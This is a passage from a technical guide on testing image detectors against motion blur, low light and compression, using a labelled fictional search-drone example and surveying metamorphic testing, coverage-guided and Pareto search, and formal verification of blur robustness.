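Other tools have similar gaps. *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026), which tests detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras, describes its simulated faults as "not calibrated replicas of a specific sensor". *VisionSIM* (November 2026) argues that robot simulators still leave out much of the noise and motion blur that dominate real measurements.

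### A motion-blur test for a search drone

The rest of this section works through a fuller test. The example is illustrative: the drone, its camera and all the results are fictional.

A rescue team wants to find people and parked cars from a drone that flies 45 metres above the ground with its camera pointing straight down. The camera has a focal length of 1,500 pixels, so at this height each pixel covers 3 centimetres of ground. The camera records 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 30 frames per second. In the image, a person is about 20 pixels across and a car about 150 by 60.

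The team first lists its operating conditions. The drone flies at up to 15 metres per second and tilts at up to 30 degrees per second, in anything from daylight to street lighting, and sends its video over a 4 Mb/s radio link. The blur-length formulas turn speed and exposure time into pixels:

| Movement | 1/1000 s | 1/250 s | 1/60 s | 1/30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying at 5 m/s | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
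| Flying at 15 m/s | 0.5 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Hovering, tilting at 30°/s | 0.8 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| 15 m/s and tilting, both in one direction | 1.3 | 5.1 | 21.4 | 42.8 |

The sweep therefore needs to run from 0 to 43 pixels. The team starts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 43, then adds points wherever the score drops sharply. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* treats such a drop as particularly worrying, because a small change in conditions causes a large loss in performance. It also advises limiting the range to conditions the system will really meet.

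**Clips.** The team films 60 ten-second clips in bright sunshine, each at a different place. The drone flies at 15 metres per second and the exposure is 1/2000 s, which keeps the motion streak to a quarter of a pixel. The team saves the clips with very light compression, and annotators mark every person and parked car by hand. Because the labels are made by hand, the detector's mistakes on sharp video count as errors, which they didn't in the Kitware demonstration. The clips contain 150 people in all.

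The team applies the same blur across the whole frame, which is a fair approximation because the ground is nearly flat and the camera points straight down. They centre the blur on each pixel so that it doesn't shift objects away from their labels, and keep its direction steady along the flight path. Moving cars would need separate treatment, because a car travelling at the same speed and in the same direction as the drone stays sharp in real footage, but the filter would blur it.

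Blur has to be applied to pixel values proportional to light, before the camera's brightness curve. If a lamp that just reaches full brightness smears over 10 pixels of black road, each pixel gets a tenth of the light, which a typical brightness curve stores as about 35% of the maximum value. Blurring the stored picture would give only 10%, so headlamps and street lamps would leave streaks much too faint.

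**Resolution.** The detector must also run at the image size it will use in flight. In the Kitware demonstration, YOLO11n processed an image 640 pixels wide. Shrinking this drone's frames to that width would leave a person less than 7 pixels across before any blur.

### Adding darkness and compression

The team records the exposure and gain the camera uses at each light level, and tests only those pairs. Blur and noise rise together as the light fades, so testing every level of blur with every level of noise would include many combinations the camera never produces.

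| Light | Exposure | Gain | Streak at 15 m/s (pixels) | Electrons from the road, per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright day | 1/1000 s | 1 | 0.5 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 1/16 of the light | 1/250 s | 4 | 2.0 | 400 | 20 |
| 1/256 of the light | 1/60 s | 15 | 8.3 | 104 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 of the light | 1/30 s | 30 | 16.7 | 53 | 7 |

The signal-to-noise ratios include 3 electrons of read noise. The four light levels and three kinds of movement (slow flight, fast flight, and fast flight while tilting) make 12 combinations. NRTK can generate such sets because its "perturbation factories" can vary more than one setting, as checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial* explains.

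The simulation should apply the damage in the order in which a camera produces it. Becker and colleagues divide that chain into the environment, the sensor and lens, the processing and encoding, and the transfer of the data. For this drone, the steps are:

1. Convert the pixel values back to amounts of light.
2. Apply the motion blur.
3. Reduce the light to match the scene and exposure, then add shot noise and read noise.
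4. Apply the gain and the brightness curve, and round to 8 bits.
5. Encode the whole clip at 4 Mb/s with the drone's own encoder.
6. Drop packets at the rate measured on the radio link.

*Restoring Without Forgetting* also adds sensor noise after motion blur. Reversing those two steps would make the test too easy, because blur averages out noise. In the third row of the table, applying the 8.3-pixel streak after the noise would cut the noise by a factor of almost three and raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to about 28. The encoder would then have less noise to encode and could keep more detail.

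The team scores each combination before and after encoding to show how much of the loss comes from the radio link. Adding up the results of separate sweeps can't show this because, as NRTK's guide warns, perturbations can interact. The detector may find a person after 8 pixels of blur or after encoding, but miss the same person after both. NRTK's validation page also cautions that effects applied one after another, in any order, may not match effects that occur at the same time in a real camera.

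### Scores, error bars and a pass threshold

An 8.3-pixel streak is 42% of a person's width but less than 6% of a car's length. An average over both would hide the difference, so the team reports results for people and cars separately. If the distances varied more, the team would also group the results within each class by object size in pixels.

The team counts a person as found if the detector reports them in at least five frames in a row, at the confidence setting it will use in flight. The detector doesn't need to report them in every frame, because a drone flying at 15 metres per second keeps a person in view for about 2.2 seconds, or 65 frames. The centre of the box can be up to 1 metre (33 pixels) from the person, because a rescuer needs only a rough position.

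Treating detections in a video as independent can make error bars too narrow. The 150 people appear in about 9,750 labelled positions, or 65 each. If the detector found 80% of these and the tester treated each as independent, the 95% interval would be about ±0.8 percentage points. But a person in dark clothing on dark ground is hard to find in every frame. The interval would be ±6 points if the detector either found or missed each person in all 65 positions, and ±10 points if it either found or missed everyone in a clip together.

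Resampling whole clips allows for this without assuming how strongly the frames depend on one another:

1. Draw 60 clips at random from the 60, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score for this new set.
3. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

If several clips came from one flight or one place, the team should resample flights or places rather than individual clips. To compare two detectors, it should score both on each resampled set and take the difference, so that both are tested on the same hard clips. It should also use the same random noise for both, as *Shifting Focus by Reliability* does by giving every method identical random draws and seeds.

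The method fails when a detector finds everyone, because every resampled set then scores 100% and the interval has zero width. Even if the 150 people were independent, finding all of them would be compatible with a true rate of about 98%.

The team has to set the pass threshold before the first run, or they will be tempted to put it just below whatever the detector achieved. NRTK's guide also recommends this, and notes that a 2% drop in detection may be harmless for counting vehicles but serious for identifying a threat. Here the detector passes if the lower end of the interval for the share of people found is at least 90%, with no more than one false alarm per minute of flight. Without the limit on false alarms, a detector could pass while marking every bush as a person.

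Suppose the blur sweep gives these results, with false alarms below the limit throughout:

| Streak (pixels) | People found | 95% interval | Cars found | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 95–100% | 99% | Pass |
| 4 | 96% | 92–99% | 99% | Pass |
| 8 | 92% | 86–97% | 98% | Fail |
| 16 | 63% | 53–73% | 96% | Fail |

The detector found more than 90% of the people at 8 pixels of blur, but it still fails at that level because the true rate could be as low as 86%. The team could film more clips to narrow the interval, or accept 4 pixels as the limit and turn it into a flight rule. At 15 metres per second, the exposure must then be no longer than 1/125 s, and at 1/60 s the drone must fly no faster than 7.2 metres per second. This rule covers only blur, and a shorter exposure at dusk means more noise, so the team still has to test blur and noise together.

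### Checking selected points with real footage

The team can't film every condition, so it checks a few, including one on each side of the limit. To test blur by itself, it flies the same route twice on one bright morning. The first flight uses an exposure of 1/1000 s. The second uses 1/60 s and a lens filter that passes about a sixteenth of the light, so the sensor collects nearly the same number of electrons and the noise hardly changes. Volunteers lie or stand at marked positions, which makes labelling quick.

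Before running the detector, testers can check the simulated blur against footage of a black-and-white board on the ground. Steady motion blurs a sharp edge into an even brightness ramp, and the section from 10% to 90% of the brightness change is 0.8 times the length of the blur streak. At 15 metres per second and a 1/60 s exposure, that section should be about 6.7 pixels wide. A much wider edge would point to vibration or an error in the focal length. A board that leans sideways in the picture would suggest rolling shutter.

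If the edge is right but the detector finds far fewer people than in the simulation, something else is the cause, perhaps the encoder or people who look different from those in the original clips. The team should find the cause before adjusting the simulation to fit. If the blur varies a lot from frame to frame, the team can calculate each frame's blur from the camera's recorded movement, as Olson and colleagues did.

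A flight at dusk, without the filter, then tests blur, noise and compression together. This flight matters most for the pass decision because it doesn't depend on the simulated steps being right. With 20 volunteers, the result will be rough. If the detector found 17 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be about 62% to 97%, even if the detections were independent. That would be enough to show that a simulated prediction of 40% was wrong, but not to confirm a pass at 90%. To confirm that, the team would need to film many more people, in different places and on different evenings.

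## Searching for failures without labels, and proving their absence

The drone team in the last section must mark 150 people by hand before it can score anything, and it learns only about the conditions it chose to test. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) showed how to avoid most of the marking. They tested three networks that placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving contest held by Udacity. Each network takes camera frames and outputs a steering angle.

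Testers can't label the correct steering angle for every possible foggy or blurred picture. But fog and blur don't change the shape of the road, so the angle should barely change when the same frame is degraded. Software testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. It links the outputs for two related inputs, so a tester can spot an error without knowing the correct output for the altered one.

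### The rule and its tolerance

Demanding exactly the same angle would raise too many false alarms, because a car can safely take a bend at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues therefore accept the angle for a degraded frame if

(θ_human − θ_degraded)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ_human is the human driver's angle on the original frame, θ_degraded the network's angle on the degraded one, and MSE the network's mean squared error on the original frames. The tester chooses λ. The method isn't quite label-free, since it uses the human angle, but the degraded copies need no new labels.

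The angles are fractions of the 25-degree maximum. The Chauffeur network has an MSE of 0.06, so λ = 5 allows an error of √0.3 ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees. The table shows how strongly the number of reported errors across all three networks depends on λ.

| λ | Error allowed for Chauffeur | Single simple changes, including blur | Fog | Rain | Combinations found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
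| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 14° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The paper's total of 6,339 erroneous behaviours uses λ = 5. Almost two-thirds of them (4,112) come from one network, Rambo, in artificial fog. Rambo works from the differences between successive frames, and fog makes those differences fainter, which may explain its poor result. The tolerance grows with a network's error. Epoch, the least accurate of the three, can be wrong by almost 18 degrees before it counts as an erroneous behaviour, so the counts are a poor way to rank the networks.

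Blur caused only 41 of the errors, but this is weak evidence that the networks cope with blur. The blur filters were mild, and none simulated motion. Tian and colleagues also counted a simple change only at settings where the network's MSE stayed within 0.03 of its original value. This rule was meant to exclude changes such as large rotations, which alter the correct angle, but it also excluded the blur settings at which a network fails most often.

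The researchers checked the reported errors by eye and judged 130 of them (2%) to be false alarms. They also retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy pictures. Its MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy pictures and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the originals.

### Neuron coverage as a guide

Testers of ordinary software check that their tests run every line of code. This check is of little use for a neural network, which runs the same code for every picture. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test picture.

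Tian and colleagues used coverage to search for useful combinations of changes. Their program applies two random changes to a frame and keeps the result if it activates neurons that no earlier picture activated. It then alters that picture again, trying the successful changes first. Single changes to 100 frames produced 7,000 pictures, which together activated 75% of the neurons in part of Chauffeur. The search reached 88% with 254 pictures.

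Later work casts doubt on whether higher coverage leads to more errors being found. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test pictures for eight networks, two of which were steering networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural. Their defects came from deliberate attacks, so the result may not fully apply to fog and blur. But *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) also argued that earlier successes probably came from searching for harmful inputs rather than from coverage itself. Similarly, stacking several changes on one picture, rather than raising coverage, could explain many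 of the errors in DeepTest.

### When the answer should change, and when it never does

The DeepTest rule would count a changed steering angle as an error even if fog had completely hidden the road. In fog that thick, no steering angle is right, and a good system would slow down or hand over to the driver. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) recommends that an expert or an automatic check confirm that the label still holds when a change to the image may have removed the object. Tests that add severe blur need the same check.

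If a system can report poor visibility, a tester could accept either the original answer or "can't tell", but limit how often the system may answer "can't tell" on clear frames.

Like any test of consistency, the strict form of the rule would pass a network that always steers straight ahead. Comparing its output with the human driver's steering angle catches this network on sharp bends, but those errors have nothing to do with fog. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) avoids counting such unrelated errors by starting only from pictures that the model gets right, meaning that its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. The search stops when a small change to the picture and the prompt lowers the IoU to 0.25 or less. This method needs labels for the original pictures, but it ensures that each failure is on a picture the model got right before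 the change.

### Searching for the worst combination

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) replaced coverage with two direct aims, which were to cause a large loss of accuracy and to keep the picture similar to the original. It combined four corruptions from the ImageNet-C family (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation), each at six levels including zero, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

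Suppose combination A lowers accuracy by 30 points with a similarity of 0.8, and B lowers it by 25 points with a similarity of 0.7. A is better on both counts, so the tester can drop B. If C lowers accuracy by 40 points with a similarity of 0.5, neither A nor C beats the other, and the tester should see both. The Pareto front is the set of combinations that no other combination beats. TESTNAV starts with 110 random combinations, creates new ones by mixing and altering their settings, and keeps the best, with a preference for combinations unlike the rest.

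Arif and colleagues also tried all 1,296 combinations on a classifier of small photographs, so they knew the true front. Of its 27 members, 18 combined at least two corruptions, so testing one corruption at a time would have missed them.

TESTNAV's savings varied across four benchmarks, three of which used text or code. It had to try between 36% and 89% of the combinations to find the whole front. Coverage did better here than its critics might expect, but not reliably. On the photographs, TESTNAV found 99% of the front, while one version of coverage found 90% and another only 50%. With a different measure of similarity, the better version of coverage matched TESTNAV.

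The method needs labels because it measures accuracy, and the test included neither motion blur nor darkness. It also favors pictures that resemble the originals, which is a problem for night video. A drone frame at dusk may be dark, blurred and noisy at once and look little like the same view at noon, but the detector still has to work on it. The drone team would do better to search within the operating conditions it has already listed.

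### Covering every strength at once

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. If there are finitely many possible settings, a tester can try them all. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that square blur filters have whole-number widths and can't be larger than the picture, so a frame with 1,080 rows allows only 1,079 of them. But real motion streaks can have any length, so a sweep over lengths always leaves some untested.

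Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, close the gaps by making the blur filter depend linearly on its strength. Their filters include camera shake and box blur. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, write filters of this kind as

K(z) = (1 − z) · identity + z · full blur

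where the identity filter leaves the picture unchanged and z runs from 0 to 1. For horizontal blur over 3 pixels, the weights are z/3, 1 − 2z/3 and z/3. As z rises, each pixel moves in a straight line from its sharp value to its blurred one. A single extra layer in front of the network can therefore produce every strength of blur from one input, z, and existing verification software can analyse the result.

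Take a row of pixels with brightness 50, 50, 200, 50, 50, which might be a thin lane marking. Full blur turns it into 50, 100, 100, 100, 50. At strength z, the centre is 200 − 100z and each of its neighbours is 50 + 50z. Suppose a tiny network calculates

score = (centre − neighbour) + 2 · max(0, neighbour − 80)

and reports a marking if the score is above 25. The max function puts a bend in the score, as similar functions do throughout real networks, so checking the two ends of the range isn't enough.

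The verifier finds the lowest value each part of the score can take over the whole range and adds these values. If the total is above 25, no strength in that range can change the answer. If not, the verifier cuts the range in half and tries again.

| Range of z | Lowest first part | Lowest second part | Guaranteed score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 75 | 0 | 75 | Proved |
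| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | Split |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 18.75 | 15 | 33.75 | Proved |
| 0.875 to 1 | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 | Proved |

The four proved ranges cover every blur strength from 0 to 1. The true lowest score is 40, at full blur. The initial bound of 0 was too low because it combined the worst values of the two parts, which occur at different strengths. Real verifiers calculate tighter bounds and can also split on individual neurons, but they face the same problem in networks with millions of weights and often run out of time.

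For this row of pixels, the proof covers every horizontal streak up to 3 pixels long, if we treat each pixel as a small, uniform square. A streak of length L between 1 and 3 gives the centre pixel a weight of 1/L, which is the filter above with z = 3(L − 1)/(2L). On the drone, where each pixel covers 3 centimetres of ground, the proof therefore covers any exposure up to 6 milliseconds at 15 metres per second. It doesn't cover other pictures, diagonal or longer streaks, or the same streaks with noise, and it doesn't show that the answer is right.

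With longer filters, z no longer stands for the length of the streak. A 9-pixel filter at half strength gives a sharp picture with a faint 9-pixel smear over it, which no steady movement produces. A proof for that filter at all strengths therefore does not cover an ordinary 5-pixel streak. A tester could cover these streaks by running separate proofs from the 3-pixel filter to the 5-pixel one, from 5 to 7 and from 7 to 9, because each real streak in between is an exact mixture of its two neighbours.

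### How much verifiers can prove

Duong and colleagues tested filters of this kind on five image classifiers with 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters. The pictures ranged from handwritten digits to small colour photographs and had at most 9,408 input values, compared with about 6.2 million for a full frame from the drone. They allowed 30 seconds for each attempt on a computer with a powerful graphics card. The table gives the results of one leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 300 problems with horizontal blur over 5, 7 or 9 pixels.

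| Changes the proof must cover | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blur filter at every strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Each weight of the filter varies separately | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| The same, with noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| The same, with noise on every pixel | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The share of proved cases fell from 56% to 17% as the range of changes widened. Duong and colleagues conclude that networks that look robust to blur alone are much weaker against blur and noise together. This is true in the worst case but probably exaggerates the danger from a real camera. Sensor noise is random, whereas verification allows every pixel to take its most harmful value, as if an attacker had chosen it.

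Some of the counterexamples may not be blur. The weights of a real blur filter add up to 1, so the picture keeps its overall brightness. In the paper's example of a filter that covers all directions from 0 to 45 degrees, 11 weights may each take any value from 0 to 0.2, so their sum can reach 2.2 and more than double the brightness. Covering every direction is useful for a shaking camera, but a tester should add the condition that the weights sum to 1.

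Proofs for object detectors are at an earlier stage. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes 52 × 52 pixel images. A case counts as proved if, after any change to the pixel values within a small limit, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. Such a proof rules out one kind of missed object, but it doesn't rule out false alarms or cover blur.

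Two projects come closer to modelling real cameras. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes verifying an industrial wildfire detector against the blur of its own sensor. The researchers trained a small network to imitate the manufacturer's formula for that blur and placed it in front of the detector. The proof therefore applies to the imitated blur, but they report that the network's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers how an image shifts and distorts when the camera moves in three dimensions, and applies this to an airport runway classifier. It deals with changes of viewpoint between frames and does not cover motion blur within a frame.

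The drone team counts a person as found after five detections in a row. A proof that the system will find a person would have to cover five frames and the movement between them. Neither the blur-filter papers nor the competition's detector test does this.

### What each method costs

The drone team's 60 clips contain 18,000 frames. The estimates below use Pham's measurement of 27 milliseconds per image for YOLO11s, TESTNAV's range of savings, and Duong and colleagues' limit of 30 seconds per proof.

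| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Time for 18,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep with 8 levels of blur | Accuracy at each level, with error bars | Levels and combinations not tested | About 1 hour |
| Search over 1,296 combinations | Particular combinations that cause failures | How often they occur, and whether others exist | 3 to 7 days |
| Proof for one blur filter | No change of answer at any strength, for each frame where the proof succeeds | Other frames, directions and kinds of damage | Up to 6 days |

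The figure for proofs is hypothetical, because YOLO11s on full frames is far harder to verify than the networks in those tests. A small classifier that checks a cropped part of the picture would be a more realistic candidate. The sweep is the only one of the three methods that estimates how often the detector will find people, so the team should run it first. If a search then finds a bad combination that the drone could meet in practice, the team can add it to the sweep and measure how much it reduces accuracy. The share of failures within the search can't be used to estimate that reduction, because the search deliberately picks bad cases.
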